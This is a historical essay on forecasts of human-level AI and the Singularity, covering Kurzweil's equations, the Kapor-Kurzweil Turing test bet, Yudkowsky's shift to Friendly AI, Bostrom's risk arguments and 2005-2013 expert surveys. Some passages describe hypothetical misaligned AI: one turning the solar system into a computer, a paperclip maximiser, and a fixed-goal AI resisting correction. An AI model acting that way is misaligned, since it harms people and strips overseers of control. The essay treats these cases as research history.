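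Moravec's examples are all successes, though, and none separates the effect of faster computers from that of better ideas in the same years. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, complained that Moravec had not tried to anticipate objections, but wrote that the paper had made him seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about how soon AI would come.

Bostrom thought that superintelligence would follow soon after human-level AI, because AIs would help to build better AIs, funding would increase, and one machine could copy another's skills without repeating the training. Even without new software, hardware progress would double the machines' thinking speed in eighteen months. At that pace, a thousandfold gain in speed takes fifteen years, so a hard takeoff would also need the other causes. He also expected people to build superintelligence even if no one could guarantee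 that it was safe.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Bostrom didn't trust Moore's law beyond 2012. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, expected it to end by 2019 but thought this would hardly matter. He plotted computing speed per $1,000 for 49 machines, starting with the mechanical calculators used in the 1890 US census. Engineers had already moved from electromechanical devices to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. Each technology improved slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, and another took over. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next. The time needed for computing speed per $1,000 to double had also shortened, from three years in the early twentieth century to one year by 2001.

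Kurzweil explained the pattern as a feedback loop in which people use each generation of tools to make the next. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, he put this into equations. *V* is computing power per dollar and *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers:

*V* = *c*₁*W*

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

In Kurzweil's equations, computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so both grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises, which he calls double exponential growth.

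The result depends on the word "proportionally". If ideas become harder to find, so that knowledge grows only with the square root of computing power, then *W* grows roughly as the square of time rather than exponentially. Kurzweil considered the opposite case, in which knowledge grows with the square of what people already know and becomes infinite on a definite date, as in Eder's extrapolation of population. He rejected it because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. He chose between such equations by how well they fitted the past, so they describe the trend but give little independent reason to expect it to continue.

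His fitted curve for *S*, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, is:

log₁₀ *S* = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, assuming 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection. In the book he used 10¹⁶. The curve reaches both figures in 2023 and reaches 10²⁶, his figure for ten billion human brains, in 2049.

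The double exponential affects the second date much more than the first. The curve's doubling time falls from about fourteen months in 2000 to eight months in 2049. If it had stayed at about fourteen months, $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computing in about 2026 and ten billion brains' worth in about 2066. Kurzweil also gave a figure of 10¹⁹ for simulating the finer behaviour of every neuron and connection, which the curve reaches in about 2031.

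Kurzweil extended the law to technology in general. He claimed that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Researchers can measure calculations per dollar, but progress as a whole has no comparable unit. The LessWrong post *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* also suggests that he cherry-picked his graphs, since many technologies have not followed the law.

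### How he reached 2029 and 2045

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil based his date for human-level AI on forecasts about hardware and neuroscience. He expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a brain by about 2020, three years earlier than in the appendix. He acknowledged that hardware alone was not enough, and for the software he relied on reverse-engineering the brain. He argued that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year and that researchers already had working models of a couple of dozen brain regions. He expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s and machines that could pass for human in conversation by 2029.

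The date for the Singularity comes from a different calculation, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs from the book:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times as much, and so adds 10²⁶ calculations per second each year.
3. That is about the capacity of all living human brains.
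4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶, so each year's new computers have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
5. Kurzweil regards a change of this size as profound enough to count as the Singularity, and sets it in 2045.

AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil's argument includes no reason why the disruption would require a factor of a billion. If a factor of a million were enough, the date would be about ten years earlier, at one doubling a year. Kurzweil's own curve also reaches the figure in step 4 in 2049 rather than 2045.

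In Kurzweil's forecast, human-level machines arrive in 2029, and computing power then follows much the same curve for another sixteen years. Yudkowsky recalls in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that after a talk in about 2004, he asked Kurzweil whether AIs that think thousands of times faster than people wouldn't improve computers much faster than Moore's law predicts. Kurzweil answered that faster research by AIs is what will keep Moore's law on track. Yudkowsky thought this was a kind of worship of graphs.

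Kurzweil's answer has some merit, since chip design does get harder as chips improve, as Hanson had pointed out in 1998. But progress would stay on the old curve only if the extra difficulty almost exactly cancelled out the researchers' extra speed, even when they were a thousand times faster, and Kurzweil gave no reason to expect that.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, predicted that none would, and Kurzweil bet against him. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

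Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 without settling the details, so the two men had to. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges chat by text with one computer and three people. Each judge spends two hours with each candidate, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The people try to seem human, and every candidate may invent a life story. To pass, the computer has to do two things:

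- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human;
- receive a median ranking for humanness at least as high as those of two of the three people.

Even if the judges could not tell the computer from the people at all, it could still fail the second condition in nearly half of single trials, because its ranking would be a matter of luck. The rules require at least three trials in a session and allow sessions before the final one in 2029.

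Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argued that a smart judge could expose a machine by asking about the human experiences that come with having a body, senses, feelings and awareness. He could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam, because he thought such exams test the recall of facts. But he thought most human knowledge is tacit, so a machine can't get it from books. He also considered the brain-as-computer idea a metaphor that scientists would eventually abandon, as they had abandoned the comparison to a telephone switchboard.

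Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, replied that machines would have real or virtual bodies. He agreed that emotion is central to intelligence and said it would be a main target of the effort to reverse-engineer the brain. On consciousness, he answered that the test measures only performance. He called the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling argument, but said AIs could also learn by dealing with people and by watching them interact online. He even thought a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass, because it would have to defend an invented past for hours.

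Kapor's argument about tacit knowledge is the easiest to test. It implies that no machine, whatever its hardware, could learn from text to talk convincingly about human experience, because text contains too little of it. His argument about consciousness matters for the bet only if a machine's lack of conscious experience would be detectable in conversation.

Kurzweil did not claim victory in 2014, when the organisers of another contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed.

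### Does enough hardware bring the software?

Bostrom and Kurzweil both accepted that hardware was not enough, and both filled the gap with neuroscience. Bostrom gave an honest guess. Kurzweil gave trends, but AI Impacts points out that he never compared them with hardware progress or turned them into years. If scanners produce twice as much data every year, it doesn't follow that researchers understand twice as much. (Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, later disputed Kurzweil on this point.)

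In his December 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky argued that the whole approach was wrong, including the use of the brain as a benchmark. In his view, the brain's computing power is only what evolution's design uses. Engineers will use a different design, and the computing power they need will fall as they learn more. AI will arrive, he argued, when the rising supply of computing power meets this falling requirement. He compared forecasters who study only the supply to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

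A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. It uses Bostrom's high estimate of the brain's computing power and assumes that available computing power doubles every eighteen months, while researchers learn enough to halve the power they need every two years. If they needed exactly a brain's worth in 1997, computers would be powerful enough in about 2012, instead of 2024 with hardware growth alone. If they knew so little in 1997 that they needed a million times as much, the date would be about 2029. A forecaster cannot work out from facts about the brain which starting point is right.

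Yudkowsky also pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Comparing computing power with energy is a little unfair to Moravec, who had at least some evidence that programs improve with more computing power. Yudkowsky argued more directly that if matching evolution's computing power made it easy to match evolution's results, supercomputers should already see and move as well as spiders. Bostrom had used the same kind of comparison to support the opposite conclusion, writing that 1970s computers had about the computing power of an insect and achieved "approximately insect-level intelligence". Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom said how to measure the intelligence of an insect or a spider.

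Several commenters thought Yudkowsky had misread Moravec as predicting strong AI for 2010. They quoted passages from *Mind Children* in which 2010 is the date for a supercomputer with the power of a brain. Moravec expected the same power in a $1,000 computer by 2030 and put human equivalence about forty years away, in 2028. On that reading, his 1988 and 1998 forecasts agree closely.

In the discussion below *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the researcher Carl Shulman defended the emphasis on hardware. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of AI researchers by only a few, so he thought hardware explained more of the progress and deserved more of a forecaster's attention. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, objected that even a constant number of researchers would keep discovering new algorithms.

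Chess gives some support to both views. One commenter estimated that modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, while hardware had improved far more than a thousandfold, so hardware mattered more by that measure. But faster computers could not practically have brought the old programs up to the modern standard, so software mattered more for reaching the best modern play. Human-level AI would also be a new level of performance, so the second comparison seems closer to what Bostrom and Kurzweil were trying to predict.

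Yudkowsky's critique responded to a newer forecast of the same kind. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate when AI would transform the world. She spread her uncertainty across several biological yardsticks. Alexander (2022) reports in *Biological Anchors* that she put the chance at 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than that, so he did not think that forecasts based on the brain are always too early.

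He also suspected that such forecasters choose their assumptions to reach a respectable answer. "Platt's law", named after Charles Platt's complaint about AI enthusiasts, is the claim that people always predict that strong AI is about thirty years away. Alexander checked it and found gaps of 22 years for Moravec in 1988, 22 for Kurzweil in 2001 and 30 for Vinge in 1993. But for Moravec and Kurzweil he used 2010 and 2023, which were their dates for hardware. Their dates for human-level AI were 2028 and 2029, which give gaps of 40 and 28 years.

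Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked what Yudkowsky was comparing these forecasts with. Christiano thought that forecasts based on the brain had done fairly well relative to the alternatives. Yudkowsky had no rival method that produced dates, and he considered it harmful to name particular years. In 1999, however, he had called 2020 the most realistic estimate for when a seed AI, meaning an AI built to improve its own design, would surpass humanity. He had also expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015.

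## From hurrying the Singularity to making it safe, 1996 to 2005

Yudkowsky cared more about the order of those two dates than about either date. He expected nanotechnological weapons to kill most people, and perhaps everyone, if they came before superhuman AI, so he wanted to build the AI first. Until 2000 he worried much less about what the AI would do, because he believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would also be moral. He gave up that belief over the next few years, and the Singularity Institute, which he had co-founded to build superhuman AI quickly, shifted its focus to making it safe.

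### Nanotechnology and 150,000 deaths a day

Nanotechnology here means the kind Drexler proposed, in which machines build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If such machines copied themselves without limit, they might consume everything alive, which is known as "grey goo". In January, Yudkowsky (1999) told the Extropians list in *Major Technologies* that the first applications of nanotechnology would be "entirely destructive". He thought that researchers at the company Zyvex or at Drexler's Foresight Institute would naively publish what they knew, and somebody would use it to destroy the Earth. The precautions he suggested included putting the equipment on the Moon next to a nuclear weapon. Billy Brown, another list member, replied that the people at Foresight had thought a good deal about how to avoid such a disaster.

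Yudkowsky nevertheless opposed banning or regulating nanotechnology. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, he argued that if the Western democracies stopped, rogue states or terrorists would develop it instead, and that a law against nanotechnology would lead to a law against AI. He added that AI hardware might depend on nanotechnology research.

His other reason for hurrying was that 150,000 people were dying every day. He saw superintelligence as a way to end death, along with poverty, cruelty and illness. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to live until superintelligence arrived.

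He didn't think waiting would gain anything. He argued that someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people could choose only which came first. A superintelligence could at least have a conscience. Delay would leave humanity with the same options, and many living people would die of old age in the meantime. He said that even if a superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, "dying in the creation of something better" would be less pointless than dying in a nanotechnological war.

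The claim about delay is the weak step in the argument. After twenty more years, humanity might have the same two technologies and a much better idea of how to make one of them safe. Someone who expects a superintelligence to be good without any help could easily overlook that benefit.

### A target date for AI

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity*, a plan for building AI before nanotechnology arrived (Yudkowsky, 2000). He estimated that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040, if work on each continued at its current pace and none of the others came first. He thought uploading was too far behind to catch up, but that money and programmers could speed up AI considerably. He therefore set 2010 as the target for finishing a seed AI, though he preferred 2005.

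His figures show why he preferred the earlier year. He had first given nanotechnology a 65 per cent chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015, with 2012 as the midpoint, and had then moved the midpoint to 2010. If the whole curve moves two years earlier, and the remaining 35 per cent is split evenly between the two ends, nanotechnology has about a one-in-six chance of arriving before 2005. It has an even chance of arriving before a project that finishes on schedule in 2010.

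Yudkowsky gave several other dates in these years, and they measure different things:

| When he wrote | What the date was for | Date |
|---|---|---|
| January 1999 | Either a Singularity or extinction | 2025; 2005 at the earliest, 2040 at the latest |
| September 1999 | AI, if other people do the work | 2020 |
| January 2000 | Target for completing his plan | 2010, preferably 2005 |
| 2001 | The Institute's own AI surpasses humans | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 |

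None of these dates came with a calculation like those of Moravec and Kurzweil. When someone on the Extropians list asked where the figure of 2020 came from, Yudkowsky answered that it was how long AI researchers would need to "think their way out of a cardboard box if I'm not running things". The 2001 range, which Ben Garfinkel quotes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), came with a warning that it was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. Yudkowsky later explained that he had reached a range of 2005 to 2020 by taking his real guess, 2008 to 2015, and widening it at both ends until the Singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside it.

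In the plan, he wrote that 2010 was the probable deadline for AI, not the most likely date. By 2001 it was also roughly his best guess, because he thought he now understood seed AI better and might need fewer resources to build one. He may have sincerely believed this, but nobody had yet built anything that could confirm it. His forecast also now matched the date by which he needed AI, so wishful thinking may have influenced it.

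The plan also contains a method for choosing between actions. For each action, you list the possible futures, multiply the probability of each by its value, and add up the results:

value of action *A* = Σ (probability of future *F* given *A*) × (value of *F*)

In Yudkowsky's example, one action has a 50 per cent chance of leading to the Singularity and a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanotechnological war, while for another action the chances are 45 and 20 per cent. If the Singularity is worth 1, war −1 and every other outcome 0, the first action has an expected value of 0.20 and the second 0.25. The second is therefore better, because lowering the chance of war by ten percentage points outweighs lowering the chance of the Singularity by five.

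The example has only one entry for the Singularity, regardless of what the superintelligence is like. Yudkowsky recognised that some kinds might be better than others, but wrote that he didn't think people could "afford to be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". He defined failure as an event that sterilises the Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the solar system. Under a literal reading of this definition, a superintelligence that killed every human would not count as a failure, because it would still exist.

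### The Singularity Institute's first aims

By September 1999 Yudkowsky was thinking about starting an organisation, and in *History of ExI and Foresight?* he asked the Extropians how the Extropy and Foresight institutes had found their first funders and volunteers. In the plan he estimated that a Singularity Institute would need about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of surviving for three years. He was "extremely reluctant" to be its founder and preferred to write the AI. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding to 27 July 2000, when Yudkowsky was twenty, and names him, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins as the founders. The Atkinses provided the money.

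The plan had called for volunteers to write a new programming language, Flare, and a general AI architecture in an open-source project modelled on Linux. Their first useful product would help programmers find errors in their code, which Yudkowsky thought would save companies enough money to create an industry around it. The industry would improve the architecture until somebody could use it to build a seed AI, which would start out less intelligent than a person. Once the Institute existed, he dropped most of this in favour of a small private team that would build the seed AI in three stages. The Institute kept Flare for a while and promoted it in 2001 under the heading "Earth Needs Flare".

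By April 2001, the Singularity Institute had added safety to its aims. That month Yudkowsky announced in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that it had become a charity. He listed its subjects as seed AI, Friendly AI and the Singularity. The Institute was also starting to promote Friendly AI to other projects, but its long-term purpose was still to "directly implement" the Singularity.

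### Joy's proposal to give the technologies up

Between the plan and the founding, Bill Joy, a much better-known technologist, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar forecasts. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and he published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. He had begun to worry after a conversation with Kurzweil in 1998. He had expected Moore's law to run out in about 2010, but progress in molecular electronics persuaded him that it could continue for another twenty years. He wrote that by 2030 people would probably be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which would be enough to achieve what Kurzweil and Moravec had in mind.

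Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products could copy themselves, and because small groups could use them with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large factories that nuclear weapons require. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant no longer pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He admitted that this would be hard to verify, but pointed out that the United States had given up biological weapons unilaterally and that an international treaty against them had followed.

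The example can support either side. The Soviet Union signed that treaty and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme, which is what Yudkowsky expected to happen with any ban. But the treaty may have kept many other countries from developing biological weapons.

Joy's worry about robots also differed from the one that later defined AI safety. He drew on Moravec's remark that species rarely survive an encounter with superior competitors, and imagined intelligent robots crowding people out, but he said little about how anyone might choose the robots' goals.

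### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky turned to that question soon after the Institute's founding. In the April 2001 revision of *The Singularitarian Principles*, he recalled that he had once been sure "that superintelligent meant super-ethical". He still thought this was probably true, but he no longer knew whether what a superintelligence found ethical would look like kindness to a human being. He wrote that things had become a bit more complicated with the invention of Friendly AI.

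Two months later, Yudkowsky (2001) published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length work on how to design an AI whose actions help people and don't harm them. He ruled out any solution that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, since it would stop working once the AI improved itself. To be cautious, he also assumed that nobody could restrain the AI by force. He therefore proposed building an AI that wants to be Friendly.

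Yudkowsky did not expect an AI to rebel against its makers. He argued that selfishness and resentment are products of human evolution, and that a machine won't have them unless somebody puts them in. He thought the more realistic problem was a machine that followed its instructions without understanding what people meant by them. In a sceptic's example that he cited, programmers ask an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and it turns the solar system into a computer to do it. Everyone in the audience can tell that this is unfriendly, which gave Yudkowsky hope. He reasoned that people must have some complex way of judging such cases, and that an AI that fully understood it might not need a list of prohibitions.

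A list would also be too rigid. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties fight bitterly over whether to drive on the left or the right, though both want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which rule causes fewer accidents and follow it, instead of taking a side. He also wanted an AI that would do the right thing even if all its programmers had been wrong about what that was.

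To make this possible, he proposed that the AI treat its goals as uncertain. It would regard the goals its programmers had given it as their best attempt to describe something, and their later corrections as evidence about what that something is. This would give the AI a reason to accept corrections that an AI with a fixed goal would have reason to resist. But the programmers would still have to specify what the goals are an attempt to describe and what counts as evidence about it, and if they got that wrong, the AI might efficiently learn the wrong thing.

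*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) was Yudkowsky's next attempt to say what the AI's goals should be. His example was a choice between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. You pick box A because you think the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In one sense you want box A, but in another you want box B, because you would choose it if you knew more. Yudkowsky called this second kind of wanting "volition". He proposed that the first superintelligence work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

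The proposal avoids permanently imposing the moral opinions of a few programmers in 2004. It also gives rival groups less reason to fight over who builds the AI, since everyone's wishes go into the result. But people's wishes might not converge as they learn more, and the outcome could depend heavily on how the programmers define "more the people they wished to be". Yudkowsky considered letting one person look at the predicted outcome and veto it. He also warned readers to beware of things that are fun to argue about. He thought the harder problem was the technical one of getting an AI to keep any chosen goal while it rewrites itself. He soon considered the paper obsolete.

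In 2005 he still intended to build the AI himself. He described the qualities he wanted in programmers for a very small team, and said the theory he planned to use was considerably deeper than the one he had published.

### Why he thought he had been wrong

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, and the autobiographical posts leading up to it, explained the mistake. In 1997 he had believed that any superintelligence would do what is right and would understand it better than people do. His supporting argument ran roughly as follows:

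1. Either life has a meaning or it doesn't.
2. If it doesn't, nothing anyone does matters, so a decision can ignore that case.
3. If it does, a superintelligence will discover the meaning and act on it.
4. So building a superintelligence is the right thing to do, if anything is.

The third step is flawed because it assumes that any mind intelligent enough to understand a moral truth would be motivated to act on it. A machine could know exactly what people mean by kindness and still have no reason to be kind, just as a person can read about the habits of ants and have no reason to build an anthill. The argument leaves out the possibility that things matter a great deal and the superintelligence is indifferent to them.

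By his own account, noticing this was not what led him to start designing Friendly AI. He started in 2000 as a precaution, in case there was no objective morality for an AI to find, and the work gradually undermined his belief that an AI would find one. A few years later he realized that if he had been competent enough to carry out his original plan, he could have killed everyone. He concluded that he shouldn't build an AI until he understood precisely how it would work.

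Yudkowsky wrote this account years afterwards, and people's stories of how they changed their minds tend to become tidier with time. But the 2001 text supports his main point, because it shows that he had partly changed his mind and still thought the old belief was probably true. He later summarised his new view as "AIs are not automatically nice". The economist Bryan Caplan agreed with that statement, though he did not share Yudkowsky's fears about AI.

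### Bostrom's case for speed and safety

Bostrom reached a similar position without having to abandon an earlier plan. *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of such disasters below 25 per cent. He listed sudden disasters roughly from most to least probable, and badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation in which we might be living. His example was a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a calculator to do it, and kills the person who asked.

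He disagreed with Joy about the remedy. He doubted that anyone could permanently prevent a technology with large commercial value, so he recommended influencing the order in which technologies arrive by slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. He put superintelligence in the second group despite its dangers.

Bostrom gave the reason in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). If superintelligence is possible, people will probably have to face its risks eventually. A superintelligence that turned out well could protect them from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to protect them from superintelligence. Suppose nanotechnology carries a 30 per cent risk of extinction and superintelligence a 20 per cent risk. If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, the total risk is 20 per cent. If nanotechnology comes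 first, humanity has to survive both, and the total risk is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44 per cent. Bostrom concluded that people should develop superintelligence as soon as possible, but "with great care".

The two halves of that advice can conflict. If hurrying superintelligence raised its risk from 20 to 50 per cent, it would be better to let nanotechnology come first. In the same paper, Bostrom warned that an AI whose top goal was to make paperclips could turn first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. He thought that an AI whose top goal was friendliness would stay friendly, because deliberately removing that goal would not be friendly. Much therefore depends on choosing the first goal well, which takes time.

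In *Astronomical Waste*, another paper from 2003, Bostrom estimated how long a delay would be worthwhile to reduce existential risk. So many people could one day live in space that, for a utilitarian who counts them all, reducing the risk by a single percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. He accepted that speed matters far more to someone who counts only people already alive.

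Yudkowsky's figure of 150,000 deaths a day comes to about 55 million a year, or 0.9 per cent of the six billion people then living. Even if superintelligence would end all death on the day it arrived, a year's delay would save more of those people than would die during it, provided the delay lowered the risk of extinction by more than about one percentage point. The deaths are therefore a reason not to waste time, but a fairly weak reason to skip safety work that has any real chance of success.

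### Early dates and the argument about goals

Early forecast dates help to explain why the Institute existed. As Garfinkel understands it, fear of nanotechnology was a substantial part of the case for founding it. The early dates also made it sensible to write at length about the goals of a machine that nobody could yet build. Someone who expected superhuman AI in 2100 could have left the problem to later researchers, but Yudkowsky thought his own team might finish in 2008.

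By themselves, however, early dates pushed him away from caution. In the January 2000 plan, he gave the nearness of nanotechnology as his reason for not being choosy about the Singularity. The argument about goals changed what the same forecast implied. An approaching deadline is a reason to build faster if intelligence brings morality with it, but otherwise it limits the time people have to learn to build safely.

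The Institute's dates became vaguer as its interest in safety grew, which fits this reading. By April 2004 it predicted on its website that people would be able to create smarter-than-human intelligence in "the next few years or decades", in a passage copied by Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*. A month later Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, described the organisation as a nonprofit for "humane AI research". If fear of an early arrival had driven the growing interest in safety, one would expect the dates to have moved closer.

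The argument about goals did depend on how fast an AI would improve. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky assumed that an AI might pass the human level and improve enormously "very quickly by the standards of human timescales". In that case, programmers would have to get its goals right before the takeoff, whenever it began.

Yudkowsky examined his mistake about goals at length but said much less about his mistakes over dates. Garfinkel made this complaint in 2022. He said he could find no similar examination of the nanotechnology forecast, an earlier case in which Yudkowsky was confident that a new technology would soon destroy the world. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had been about twenty, had called the 2001 estimate a guess and had since disowned everything he wrote in those years. That is a fair defence of his character, but it doesn't explain why the forecasts were wrong.

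## What transhumanists and AGI researchers expected, 2005 to 2013

Between 2005 and 2013, researchers and enthusiasts surveyed transhumanists, readers of Yudkowsky's writing, and people who were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), another name for human-level AI. In most of the surveys that asked for a date, the median answer fell between 2035 and 2085, decades after the 2008 or 2010 that Yudkowsky had thought likely in 2001. But the surveys asked about different events, and many respondents already had a strong interest in the subject.

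### The surveys

AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) compares most of the surveys that collected predicted dates. The table below also includes two surveys of readers of LessWrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and three surveys of transhumanists and people close to them. Where a result lists three years, these are the median years by which respondents saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of the event.

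| Survey | Respondents | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 contributors to reports on "converging technologies" | When the computing power and knowledge will exist to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain" | Median 2085 |
| AI@50, 2006 | People at a conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary | When computers will "simulate every aspect of human intelligence" | Median more than 50 years away |
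| Klein, 2007 | 888 "friends" | "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" | About half before 2050 |
| World Transhumanist Association, 2007 | Members | Whether new technologies will cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040" | Almost a third agreed |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | A machine that passes a Turing test | 2020, 2040, 2075 |
| LessWrong, 2009 | Fewer than 200 readers | The year of the Singularity | Median 2067 |
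| Future of Humanity Institute, 2011 | 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence | Human-level machine intelligence, if no global catastrophe halts progress | 2028, 2050, 2150 |
| LessWrong, 2011 | About 1,090 readers | The year of the Singularity | Median 2080 |
| Kruel, 2011–12 | 37 people, about half of them in AGI | AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025, 2035, 2070 |
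| Hanson, from 2012 | About 10 AI experts | Progress towards human level in their own subfield over 20 years | Mostly 10 per cent or less |
| Terasem, 2012 | 818 people online | What will happen in the next 50 to 100 years | 56.5 per cent chose "accelerating progress, then Singularity" |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012 | 72 people at AGI conferences | A machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person | 2022, 2040, 2065 |
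| Müller and Bostrom, 2012 | 43 people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | The same | 2023, 2048, 2080 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2013 | 29 leading AI researchers | The same | 2022, 2040, 2075 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2013 | 26 members of the Greek AI association | The same | 2020, 2050, 2093 |
| Hughes, 2013 | Readers of a technology ethics institute's website | Abrupt, cataclysmic change by 2050 | 52 per cent of supporters of singularitarianism agreed, and 31 per cent of others |

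In surveys where respondents gave probabilities, the median date for an even chance of AI fell between 2035 and 2050. Single predictions varied more, perhaps partly because a person who names one year might mean the most likely year or the year by which the odds are even. These years can be far apart for someone who thinks AI will probably come by 2040 but might take centuries.

### What counted as arrival

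Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI, ran the AGI-09 survey with Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel. When some respondents asked what kind of Turing test the survey meant, the surveyors encouraged them to imagine an hour-long one, since a chatbot might pass a five-minute test with tricks. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* infers that the surveyors had ordinary conversation in mind, rather than a test of everything a person can do in writing. The median date of 2040 may therefore be for a machine that can chat convincingly but can't do most people's jobs.

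Respondents to the same survey also estimated when AI would pass a third-grade school test, do research worthy of a Nobel prize, and surpass humans altogether. They agreed that superhuman AI wouldn't come before the other three milestones, but they agreed on little else about the order. Since people who work on AGI don't agree whether conversation is easier than Nobel-quality science, it is risky to treat a predicted date for one as a date for the other.

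The blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed researchers and other experts and got the earliest median, 2035. His question covered only science, mathematics, engineering and programming, so a machine could qualify without being able to look after a child or run a shop. He also told people to assume favourable political and economic conditions and no global catastrophe. Assumptions like these bring the date forward. If someone sees a 20 per cent chance that something will go wrong and prevent AI, and a 50 per cent chance of AI by 2035 otherwise, their overall probability of AI by 2035 is only 40 per cent.

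The latest date, a median of 2085, came from a survey by the sociologist William Bainbridge. Differences in wording can't explain why it was so late, because Bainbridge asked when people would have the means to build a machine equivalent to the brain, which should come no later than the machine itself. His respondents were mostly experts from government, universities and companies who had written about nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science, and few worked in AI. They may have known less about the field than the people at AGI-09, or had less reason to hope for quick success.

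The AI@50 question set a very high standard, since a computer would have to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The answer "more than 50 years" is also hard to use, because it could mean 2060 or 2500.

LessWrong asked its readers about the Singularity, a word they could understand in any of the three senses Yudkowsky had distinguished. The question also didn't make clear how to account for the possibility that the Singularity would never happen, so two readers with identical beliefs could give different years. If both thought there was a 20 per cent chance that it would never happen, one might set that possibility aside and name the year by which half of the remaining probability fell, when the overall chance was only 40 per cent. The other might name the later year when the overall chance reached 50 per cent.

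Some people also suspected that an earlier question in the 2011 LessWrong survey, which mentioned the year 2100, had pulled the answers towards that date. The organiser changed the question order after 104 responses and found no significant difference between the answers given before and after.

Hanson asked AI experts how far their own subfields had moved towards human-level ability in the past twenty years, rather than asking them for predictions. About half said between 5 and 10 per cent of the way, and hardly anyone gave a higher figure. At a steady 10 per cent every twenty years, a subfield would take 200 years to cover the whole distance, and at 5 per cent it would take 400. Only one of the six people who commented on acceleration thought progress was speeding up.

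This method has some merit because, as AI Impacts points out, experts know more about what their field has done than about what it will do. But AI Impacts also warns that past progress is hard to convert into a fraction of the way to human level. The extrapolation is also very sensitive to the assumption of a steady pace. If a subfield had covered 10 per cent of the distance in twenty years, and its progress then doubled in each new twenty-year period, it would need fewer than fifty more years. A larger survey in 2016 included similar questions, and the answers did not appear to imply such long waits, though nobody had analysed them carefully.

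### Who answered

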